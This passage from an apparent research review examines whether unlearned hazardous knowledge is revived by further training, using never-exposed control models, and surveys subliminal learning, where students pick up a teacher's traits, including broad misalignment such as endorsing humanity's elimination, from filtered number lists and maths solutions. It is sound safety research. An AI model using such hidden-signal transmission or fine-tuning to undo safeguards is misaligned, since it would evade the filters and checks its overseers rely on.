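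The same caution applies to Sondej and Yang's unlearning method, after which retraining recovered little hazardous biology. They argue that earlier methods damage general knowledge, which retraining then repairs. When they made a small Llama model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, the update also weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84% as much. Their method leaves out the parts of each update that are common to many texts. The low recovery is meaningful because the same retraining restored knowledge after two older methods, but this retraining could still miss knowledge that the new method hides in a different way.

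A failed attempt to find an ability is stronger evidence that the ability is absent when the method more often finds abilities known to be present. Suppose a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and the method never finds an ability that isn't there. If the method finds 90% of hidden abilities, a failure lowers the probability that the ability is present from 50% to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9%. If it finds only 30%, the probability is still 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or 41%. Investigators should estimate this detection rate on several kinds of hidden ability. Five solved examples would have looked like a reliable method if they had been tested only on password-locked models, but they recovered almost nothing from the circuit-broken ones.

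## Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

A never-exposed control shows what further training does to a model that has nothing to recover. If the same training improves only the model that once had the knowledge, it revived something in that model's weights. If both improve equally, the training taught them something, although this may be no more than the answer format. When both improve by different amounts,

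reactivated part = gain of the once-exposed model − gain of the never-exposed model

This design doesn't require deciding in advance how unrelated the training data are. Any useful facts in ten general biology papers would help the control too, so subtracting the control's gain removes their effect. The design assumes that the two models would otherwise learn equally well from the data, which is often not true of real controls.

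### Forgotten photographs

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers because it is easy to train a control model that never had the knowledge being tested. With a language model, it is hard to list every document that contributes to its knowledge of viruses, and the model can also infer facts that were not in its training data. Individual photographs avoid both problems, and retraining a small classifier without some of them takes little compute.

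They trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 aeroplane pictures, a tenth of that class. They applied a range of unlearning methods to the trained network. As a control, they trained another network from the same random starting weights on the remaining 49,500 pictures.

Siddiqui and colleagues chose pictures of aeroplanes that networks tend to get wrong unless they have trained on those exact pictures. The control got slightly under half of them right. On typical pictures it would have scored nearly 100%, leaving nothing to measure, because a network that has seen thousands of aeroplanes recognises most new ones.

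After unlearning with methods such as circuit breaking or training on random labels for the forgotten pictures, accuracy on the forget set was around 50%. Ten more epochs on the retain set, which contained none of those pictures, raised it to nearly 100%. The control received the same training and stayed at about 50%, so the whole gain of roughly 50 points came from reactivating forgotten knowledge.

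The researchers also added some of the forgotten pictures to the training data and tested the networks on the others. This raised the control's score a little, since odd aeroplanes can teach a network something about other odd aeroplanes. But when the 500 forgotten pictures came from all ten classes, the added pictures did not help the control with the rest. Without a control, an investigator would have had to guess how much of each gain was new learning.

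Recovery was somewhat weaker when the networks trained on new pictures from the same classes instead of the retain set. This fits Stone and Jupp's result that, in linear networks, relearning old material generally restores more than learning new material does.

### Weight distance and connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that recovery was easy because unlearning had barely moved the network. They measured the distance between the original and unlearned weights as

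distance = √(sum over all weights of (unlearned weight − original weight)²)

The methods that recovered most easily had the smallest distances. A second measure, linear mode connectivity, uses networks blended from the two:

blended weight = (1 − a) × original weight + a × unlearned weight

As a goes from 0 to 1, accuracy may stay high throughout or collapse in the middle. If it collapses, a barrier of badly performing networks lies between the two. A barrier separated the original network from the retrained control, but not from a network unlearned with SCRUB, one of the methods whose effect was easily undone.

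They built three unlearning methods on these measures:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning makes the network halfway between the original and the unlearned one perform badly, which creates a barrier.

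The first two resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. The third created a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted recovery less well. How far the weights moved therefore predicted resistance better than the size of the barrier did. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

A large distance between two models' weights can't prove that knowledge is gone. Reordering the neurons in a network's middle layer, along with their connections, moves the weights a long way without changing any output. Weight measures are useful for predicting which models will recover, but testing whether the knowledge is gone requires a comparison with a control.

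### Filtered language models as controls

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained the closest equivalent to a model that never had knowledge of hazardous biology. Their models have 6.9 billion weights and trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with extra science papers and instruction data. To build the filters, they used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter deletes every document that contains at least two of these terms. The weak filter does the same in the first stage, but in the second it keeps flagged documents that a classifier labels harmless.

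| | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Final-stage documents removed | 0% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple-choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The strong filter's slightly higher multiple-choice score is probably due to chance, since with 868 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The general scores are close. This matters for a control because a filtered model that was worse at everything might also be worse at learning.

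The once-exposed models were copies of the unfiltered model with a safeguard added after training. One safeguard was circuit breaking, and the other combined it with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model to resist.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned all these models on WikiText for more than 10,000 steps. Both safeguards quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change. The filtered models had room to improve, since the strongly filtered one started almost 12 points below the unfiltered model on cloze. If the models had learned the tested biology from WikiText, the filtered models' scores should have risen too.

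Another of their experiments shows how a control catches a misleading gain. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained blocked terms. The unfiltered model's robust multiple-choice score rose from 43.55% to 45.62%, which might have looked like recovered biology. But the filtered model rose from 33.87% to 35.83%. The difference between the two gains is

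2.07 − 1.96 = 0.11 percentage points

or about one question out of 868. Practice with the format probably explains both gains.

### Teaching the filtered models

If a filtered model had no relevant knowledge and improves after training on text about the missing subject, the improvement is transmission. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning filtered models on the 24,453 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, which include the sources of the test questions. Training ran for two epochs, up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved somewhat but stayed well below the unfiltered model.

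The content of the fine-tuning data made a clear difference. In a separate comparison, the team fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on 150 million tokens of either these papers or the filtered-out pretraining documents that their classifier rated most relevant to hazardous biology. The papers raised WMDP-Bio scores more, especially in the cloze format. In Łucki and colleagues' RMU model, by contrast, general biology had restored almost as much knowledge as hazardous biology.

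Even in a filtered model, a higher score does not always mean the model has learned more biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers with false information and added the rewritten text to the final stage of pretraining. They expected this to lower the filtered model's scores, but it often raised them. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so they suspect the text made the model better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

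### Relearning speed as evidence

When the training data contain the missing knowledge, both models should eventually improve, but the model previously trained on it should usually improve faster. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares the two kinds of model on TOFU's questions about invented authors. When trained on the forget set, models unlearned by common methods quickly regained the forgotten answers, while a model retrained without those answers learned them more slowly.

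Psychologists call this advantage "savings". *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests for it in speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, by counting the training steps they need to relearn the first. To locate the advantage, it swaps groups of layers between these models and models trained only on the second language, then repeats the relearning.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and compared how they relearned biology after attempts to remove it by filtering, RMU, or Selective Gradient Masking. Selective Gradient Masking reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero after training.

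They then trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. The RMU model took 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without biology articles took 325 steps. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science took 350 steps, and so did the model with the reserved part removed.

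*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) report similar tests with medicine as the missing subject. For the largest model in each paper, the table gives the number of training tokens needed to match an unfiltered model, relative to the number needed by a model trained on data with whole documents filtered out.

| | Shilov and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
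|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| Removing individual medical tokens | | 8.7 | 2.16 |
| Reserved part set to zero | 1.08 | | |
| Suppression during pretraining | | | 20.4 |

RMU looks fragile in the first two columns but not in the third, probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had already trained on filtered data and so had little medical knowledge to recover. The model's loss on medical text fell steeply at first, then approached that of the model with filtering alone. This early drop suggests that training quickly removed RMU's noise, and that the model then had to learn medicine at about the usual rate.

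The last row shows that slow learning doesn't prove a model never encountered a subject. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data, but interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to apply gradient ascent to them. The resulting model, with about one billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. It had been trained on more medical text than the filtered model, yet it learned medicine about 20 times more slowly. Slow learning can therefore mean that earlier training made the subject harder to learn.

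Loss on medical text is also an imperfect measure of medical knowledge. A model can lower this loss partly by learning the vocabulary and style of medical articles, which may be why the filtered model caught up after so little training.

### Chess models with and without a forgotten skill

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained models on chess games written as sequences of moves and studied whether the models could respond legally to check, when the opponent threatens the king. For one set of models, they left the replies to check in the games but gave no training signal for predicting them. Other models learned the skill normally, and the researchers then removed it by gradient ascent, by a method like RMU, or by no longer training on it.

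The models compared were equally good at predicting other moves and assigned the same total probability to legal replies to a check. When the training signal for those replies returned, models that had never been supervised on them needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had once had it.

In the most direct test, models were trained without any signal for replies to check. Competence was measured as the probability on legal replies divided by the total probability on legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger. Models unlearned by gradient ascent reached 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps, while the never-supervised models changed by less than 0.03. Training that contained no new information about check restored the skill only in models that had learned it before.

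The size of the advantage varied by subject. Never-supervised models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens as models that had once had the skill for closing rings in text descriptions of molecules, but only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many for subject–verb agreement in web text. In some cases, therefore, they were faster at agreement. Removal had left the agreement skill above the never-supervised level before retraining began. Because the ratio varies this much, no fixed value can serve as a threshold for reactivation.

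### Filter leaks

A filtered model is rarely a perfect control for never having seen the knowledge, because filters miss some relevant documents. In tests on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught about 98% of those on hazardous biology. The remaining 2% could matter, since Marosi and Antal's small chess models needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill if they had kept the training signal for 3% of the moves made in reply to check.

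Relevant passages also occur in documents on other subjects. According to Rathi and Radford, removing medical documents left their largest model about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens, wherever they appeared, lowered that fraction to less than 1/7,000. Much of the medical knowledge that remained after document filtering therefore probably came from medical passages in other documents.

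If some of the knowledge leaks through the filter, unrelated training may revive it in the filtered model too. Subtracting that gain from the once-exposed model's gain would then understate reactivation. This problem probably doesn't affect O'Brien and colleagues' WikiText result, because the filtered models didn't improve at all.

### Related knowledge

Fast learning can also come from related knowledge. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models. Much of what makes a good reply to a check also makes a good move in other positions, which the models had seen in training.

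The never-supervised chess models also learned the skill quickly once its training signal returned. Starting from their most advanced checkpoints, they needed at most 0.1 to 0.8% of the tokens that a new network needed, or 3 to 7.5% including a short warm-up on other moves. An investigator who compared them with an untrained network would wrongly conclude that they already had the skill, so the control needs the same general training as the model being tested.

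To test whether these models were just good at learning anything, Marosi and Antal made a false rule by shuffling the labels of the chess moves. New networks learned the true and false rules at almost the same speed. The never-supervised models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one, so their general chess knowledge helped specifically with the true rule. Learning true facts faster than shuffled ones is therefore not proof of earlier exposure either.

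Related knowledge may limit how long filtering works. Marosi and Antal trained a model with seven billion weights on a corpus without 97% of its documents about the programming language Rust. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Then training this model on the unfiltered corpus closed half of the gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

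They contrast this with O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning, which used only 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, compared with up to 13% in theirs. But Rust makes up only about 0.22% of their corpus, so the Rust text the model saw amounted to at most about 0.03% of its pretraining tokens (0.13 × 0.22%). The amount of relevant text therefore doesn't explain why Rust came back more easily than hazardous biology. The 3% of Rust documents that remained and Rust's similarity to other programming languages are more likely reasons.

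### Different starting points

A model can also learn more slowly than another because it is weaker in general. Shilov and colleagues checked for this in their model with the reserved part removed, which had a slightly higher loss on general text than the filtered models. They fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose general loss matched that of their model. In the later stages of fine-tuning, their model behaved like the matched checkpoint trained without biology articles, so general weakness may explain part of its resistance.

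Gains are also hard to compare when the starting scores differ, because a model that starts lower has more room to improve. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* handles this by saving a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning and retraining each one. It then compares pairs of checkpoints that had nearly the same score before retraining and similar loss on WikiText.

Further training may improve an unlearned model by repairing damage from the unlearning, not just by recovering knowledge. To separate the two effects, an investigator can apply the same unlearning method to the control and then give both models the same further training. Repair should help both, so any extra gain in the model that was once exposed to the knowledge is better evidence of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues have released models that combine filtered training data with circuit breaking, which would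 suit this test.

### The cost of a control

O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU hours to pretrain one model, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The contract for all their pretraining runs cost $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for a model, so almost all the expense comes from pretraining again.

Researchers can avoid much of this cost by using the filtered and unfiltered models that the team released, but these are suitable controls only for each other and for models derived from them. A filtered model with a different architecture and training data would be a poor match for Zephyr-7B, which Łucki and colleagues used in their experiments.

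Selective Gradient Masking needs only one training run to make a matched pair. The trained model has the knowledge, and setting the weights reserved for that knowledge to zero produces a model without it. Some knowledge still leaks into the other weights when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues tested this with Spanish as the removed language, leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

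## When a teacher's unrelated outputs transmit something new

Training on unrelated text may give a model knowledge it never had if another model wrote the text, because a model's outputs can carry traces of what that model knows or prefers. Subliminal learning is the best-studied case. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists, code and mathematics solutions that gave no visible sign of the teacher's trait, and the students often acquired it.

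### Giving a teacher a trait and filtering its outputs

Each experiment starts with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is either fine-tuned or given a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation.

In the main experiment, the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI. The teacher's system prompt began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The teacher then wrote 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter discarded lists that broke the required format (23 to 38%, depending on the teacher), and the researchers drew 10,000 at random from the rest. The student trained on these for ten epochs without the system prompt, then answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal. It named the owl in more than 60% of its answers, compared with 12% before training. For all ten animals and trees in the experiment,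 students named the teacher's favourite more often after training.

A student trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano without the owl prompt showed no comparable shift, so training on numbers does not by itself create the preference. Numbers from teachers prompted to favour other animals did not raise the share of owl answers either, and often lowered it. The student's new preference therefore depended on which animal the teacher's prompt named.

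Short Python programs also transmitted preferences. The filter first removed programs that contained the animal's name (2.5 to 5.4% of the total), then those in which GPT-4.1 detected even a subtle reference (less than 1%).

To make a teacher with a more worrying trait, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training makes a model misaligned on many subjects besides programming. They also made two control teachers, one trained on secure code and one on the same flawed code with prompts that explicitly requested it for teaching purposes.

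| Teacher's trait | Training data | What the filter removed | Result | Control students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love of owls | Number lists | Lists in the wrong format | Owl answers rose from 12% to more than 60% | No comparable shift |
| Misalignment | Number lists | Also lists with any of 34 numbers that have bad associations, such as 666 | Almost 10% of answers misaligned | Less than 1% |
| Misalignment | Worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems | Wrong answers and solutions that GPT-4.1 found suspicious | About 8% of answers misaligned | Less than 1% |

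The mathematics filter discarded 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The remaining solutions look ordinary; one is about how far a night guard walks around a warehouse. Yet some students trained on them answered neutral questions by endorsing the elimination of humanity. The test questions ended with an instruction that resembled the training format, which increased the effect.

### Could the data contain hidden references?

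Several results make it unlikely that the students understood a hint that the filter missed. The number lists use only 16 different characters, none of them letters. A language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the same training examples in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt, instead of fine-tuning on them, did not reliably change its favourite animal. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the transfer, even though it would have preserved a hint carried by particular numbers.

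The strongest evidence comes from pairing different models. Cloud and colleagues tested every combination of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o as teacher and student, using only animal preferences that each model could transmit to a copy of itself. Students reliably acquired the preference only from a teacher of the same type, except that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting weights, transmitted preferences to each other. Transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B also largely failed. If the numbers had encoded a preference for owls in some general way, a different model should have been able to learn it.

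*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as a random network that converts a preference into small shifts in the numbers it writes. Training a student with the same network can recover the preference from those shifts, but a student with a different network would learn something else from them. The conversion preserves no meaning, so a small change to the data, such as reordering it, can destroy the signal.

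### The shared-weights theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher on any inputs cannot move the student away from the teacher's own change. Let w₀ be the starting weights that both models share. The teacher takes one small training step to w₀ + εd, where d is the direction that reduces its own loss fastest and ε is a small number. For an input x, let g be the direction of weight change that raises the network's output on x fastest. For a network with one output, the argument is short:

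1. The teacher's output on x changes by about ε(g · d). The dot product g · d is positive if g and d point in broadly the same direction, negative if they point in opposite directions, and zero if they are perpendicular.
2. The student is still at w₀, so the gap between its output and the teacher's is this same amount.
3. To close the gap, gradient descent moves the student's weights by αε(g · d)g, where α is the learning rate.
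4. The dot product of this movement with d is αε(g · d)².

A square cannot be negative, so its average cannot be negative over any collection of inputs, whether they are number lists, noise or encyclopedia articles. If the average is above zero and the steps are small enough, the student also improves on the loss the teacher trained on. The full proof covers networks with many outputs and the usual loss function for language models.

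A network with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Its output is a × x₁ + b × x₂, and both weights start at 1. The input (2, 1) stands for the question about owls, so the starting answer is 3. Training moves the teacher's weights along (2, 1) to (1.2, 1.1), which raises its answer to 3.5.

On the unrelated input (1, −1), the teacher's output has risen from 0 to 0.1. A student that learns to output 0.1 on this input moves its weights along (1, −1) to (1.05, 0.95). Its answer to the owl question rises from 3 to 3.05, a tenth of the teacher's change, although it never trained on that question.

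Training the student on more unrelated inputs can transmit more of what the teacher learned. On (0, 1), for example, the teacher's output is 1.1. Only the weights (1.2, 1.1) match the teacher on both unrelated inputs, so a student that learned both outputs would copy the teacher completely. Some inputs, such as (1, −2), transmit nothing because the teacher's output on them is the same before and after its training, in this case −1.

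Suppose instead that the student starts at (2, 1). Its output on (1, −1) is 1, and learning to output 0.1 moves its weights to (1.55, 1.45). Its answer to the owl question falls from 5 to 4.55. Imitating the untrained teacher would have lowered it to 4.5, so the teacher's training still raises the answer by 0.05. The student's different starting point has a much larger effect. In a real network, the two models would also have different gradients, so the teacher's training could shift the student in a direction unrelated to what the teacher learned.

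### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem guarantees a direction but no minimum size, so the student's movement could be almost perpendicular to the teacher's and have no noticeable effect on the student's behaviour.

It also does not guarantee the recovery of any particular fact, because it concerns the average loss over everything the teacher trained on. For example, a teacher might learn two facts, one stored in each weight of the small network, through training that raises both weights by 0.1. Its output on the unrelated input (3, −1) then rises by 0.2. A student that matches this rise changes its weights by 0.06 and −0.02. This moves it towards the first fact and away from the second, but its average loss on the two still improves.

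The experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions. The students take many steps, and they learn from filtered samples of the teacher's output rather than the full probabilities the teacher assigned. The theorem also does not directly cover the owl-loving teacher, because a system prompt does not change any weights. However, Cloud and colleagues obtained similar results with teachers they had fine-tuned to prefer an animal.

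The effect can persist over many training steps in a small network. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied this in an image classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the student's individual training steps in a similar classifier were noisy but consistently tended to improve its performance on the task the teacher had learned. This tendency was close to zero when the student and teacher had different starting weights.

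### Learning digits from noise

That classifier provides the clearest example of transmission. Cloud and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The network has one output for each of the ten digits, plus extra outputs that have no assigned meaning (50 in the main version).

The teacher has ten outputs for classifying digits, plus some extra outputs. It trains on labelled digits, and only the digit outputs count toward the loss, but the extra outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs. It is then tested on classifying real digits with its own digit outputs.

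Cloud and colleagues report high accuracy, which approached the teacher's as they added more extra outputs. Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single hidden layer:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, only the extra outputs' own weights trained | 8.37% |
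| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The untrained student's weights were random, so it had no digit knowledge to recover. The noise images contained no digits either, so the knowledge can only have come from the teacher's outputs. The theorem also predicts that if the teacher had learned from labels with 3 and 8 swapped, the student would tend to swap them too.

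The signal was more than large enough to carry this knowledge. In the version of the experiment with three extra outputs and 60,000 noise images, the student learns from 180,000 numbers, which could hold 5.76 million bits at 32 bits each. The labels of the 50,000 digits that the teacher trained on hold at most about 166,000 bits.

Shared starting weights mattered in both studies, but the student and teacher did not need to share all of them. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time. The student could still learn to recognise digits with new hidden layers if there were enough extra outputs. It could even have a different architecture from the teacher. But its accuracy stayed at chance when the ten digit outputs had new weights.

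Brockers and colleagues explain this by the two sets of output weights. Each extra output is a fixed mixture of the units in the last hidden layer, so a student that matches enough of these mixtures has to develop hidden activity similar to the teacher's. Its digit outputs then convert this activity into an answer. The student never trains its digit output weights, but they still work because the teacher's barely move from the same starting values. The shared output weights contain no knowledge of digits, but the student needs them to decode what it has learned.

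Imitating the untrained teacher can partly substitute for sharing its starting weights. Cloud and colleagues gave the student different starting weights but first trained it to match the untrained teacher's extra outputs, and it recovered some of the effect. With three extra outputs, its accuracy levelled off at about 37%.

Students learn less from a teacher's unrelated outputs when the task is harder. Brockers and colleagues tested sets of handwritten characters with 2 to 47 classes and found that the student's accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, while the teacher's remained high. With a single extra output, the student could reach about 83% accuracy on digits, but only with a very large number of noise images.

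### How a language model acquires the preference

A student trained on a language model's outputs gets much less information than the digit student, because it sees one sampled number at a time rather than the exact values of the teacher's outputs. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* how a preference can still pass from teacher to student.

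A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, changes its behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues calculated one for the teacher's prompt by subtracting the model's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under the prompt about loving cats. They then intervened in both models:

- When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations as it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had its prompt.
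- When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, its numbers did transmit the preference.
- Fine-tuning gave the student a vector that pointed in a similar direction. Restoring the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

The vector affects many outputs, including which numbers the model tends to write. By learning it, the student can predict all 10,000 lists a little better without memorising them. Learning the vector also changes the student's answers about animals, because the vector affects those as well as the numbers. Other models represent concepts differently, which would explain why they don't acquire the preference. Steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under a prompt for the same trait.

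The post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls this the most predictive theory so far, but describes the transfer as fragile and not fully understood. Blank and colleagues also say the vector does not account for the whole effect in Qwen.

### How dependable is the effect?

Some replications have produced large effects. Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the cat experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training, 2.9% after training on an unprompted teacher's numbers, and 91.1% after training on the cat-loving teacher's numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also confirmed the general result for this model, with somewhat larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes.

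Other models and settings often show little or no transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA update, which sets how many independent directions the added weights can use. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

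The prompt used in the test can matter just as much, because a student tested under a different prompt from the one used in training could easily appear to have acquired nothing. A Qwen student trained with its default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Most of the effect came from changes to how the model processed the word "Qwen" in the default prompt.

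Blank and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. They also found none with plain gradient descent, the method the theorem describes, even when the student imitated the teacher's numbers about as well. Transfer did appear with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which keeps a few weights with very large gradients from dominating. The theorem's guarantee is therefore little help in predicting whether a language model will change noticeably. In the small digit classifier, however, Cloud and colleagues found the effect with plain gradient descent too.

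Ordinary text can also carry a preference. In one of Li, Ying and colleagues' experiments, training a student on a cat-loving teacher's answers to medical questions raised the student's rate of cat answers to 34.3%, compared with 90.8% when the training data was the teacher's random numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary sentences as training data. Two of five animal preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not significantly.

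A related method works across different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which the teacher selects the training data but writes none of it. The data are pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. The method scores each pair by how much a hidden prompt, such as one encouraging flattery, increases the teacher's preference for the chosen response, then keeps the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 740,000. Students from other model families can acquire the trait that the prompt encourages from these pairs, perhaps because many models associate the selected responses with it. Using a student with a different base model therefore does not always protect against hidden signals in training data.

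### Did the student already have the preference?

The digit student clearly learned something new. The owl experiment is harder to classify because the student may already have had everything it needed to act as if it loved owls.

In the main experiment, the teacher and the student had the same weights and differed only by a few sentences in the teacher's prompt. Given the same prompt, the student would have talked about owls immediately. On this reading, training on the numbers selected one of many dispositions the student could already express.

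Selecting a disposition takes very little information. The number of bits needed to encode the answer "owl", log₂(1/p), fell from 3.06 to 0.74 as its probability p rose from 12% to 60%, a reduction of 2.32 bits. In Li, Ying and colleagues' experiment, the number for "cat" fell from 5.0 bits to 0.1. Both changes are tiny compared with the RMU model's gain in biology, which represented 537 bits.

Several findings support the selection reading:

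- Cloud and colleagues noticed in early experiments that transfer was more reliable for animals the model already named fairly often.
- Blank and colleagues compared 16 animals in Qwen. The better a steering vector could make the untrained model favour an animal, the better that preference transferred (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering had no effect and neither did the teacher's numbers.
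- *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that transfer depends mostly on the concept in the teacher's prompt, such as cats, and very little on whether the teacher loves or hates it. The signal then seems to point to a concept without specifying an attitude to it.

An example from Blank and colleagues conflicts with the last point. They write that a cat student never names the cat as its least favourite animal. A vector could make a concept more prominent and also carry some attitude towards it, and the balance between these effects may vary by prompt.

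The evidence for transmission comes from the controls. Reactivation in an unlearned model does not depend on who wrote the training text, but in the owl experiment the outcome depended on the teacher's prompt. Students came to favour owls when trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love owls, while numbers from an unprompted teacher produced no comparable change. The student's weights did not contain the information about which animal to favour, so it must have come from the teacher.

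Blank and colleagues' experiments with random steering vectors also support this reading. When they added a random vector to a teacher's activations, the student learned to reproduce its effects on the activations, even though nothing in the student's weights could have specified that vector beforehand. But the random vectors did not produce a recognisable trait. A direction learned from the teacher affected the student's behaviour in a meaningful way only if the model already associated something with it.

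Both readings are therefore partly right. The teacher transmitted the choice of owls, but the student already knew what an owl was and how to praise one. The misalignment results probably have a similar explanation. The teacher was fine-tuned on insecure code, so its calls for violence must have drawn on what GPT-4.1 had learned in pretraining. The student, another copy of GPT-4.1, had learned the same things.

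### Facts and skills

Knowledge that the student lacks is a different matter, because a signal cannot select a fact that isn't there. The teacher would have to transmit the content itself. Experiments so far cover the following cases:

| What the teacher had | Could the student already do it? | Did it pass through unrelated outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for an animal or tree | Yes, with a suitable prompt | Often, when teacher and student shared a base model |
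| Broad misalignment | Probably | Yes, in about 8 to 10% of answers |
| A random steering vector | No | Yes, but without a recognisable trait |
| Digit recognition in a small network | No | Yes, through exact output values |
| Specific facts known only to a language-model teacher | No | Apparently untested |
| A new skill known only to a language-model teacher | No | Apparently untested |

The digit result shows that a student can learn a skill from a teacher's unrelated outputs, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The student received exact output values, shared the teacher's output weights and had to learn only ten classes. A language model's sampled text carries much less information about the teacher's internal state. A single vector that affects every output in a similar way also seems poorly suited to storing many separate facts. Cloud and colleagues leave open which traits,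 especially complex ones, a student can acquire this way.

An experiment with invented facts could settle much of this. Researchers would train two copies of one model, the teachers, on the home towns of the same 1,000 fictional people, giving each person a different random town for each teacher. Both teachers would then write lists of three-digit numbers, and researchers would train a fresh copy of the original model, a student, on each teacher's lists. They would use four-choice questions to test whether each student's answers matched its own teacher's towns more often than the other teacher's. The original model could not have learned these towns beforehand, so any reliable difference would show that the number lists had transmitted facts.

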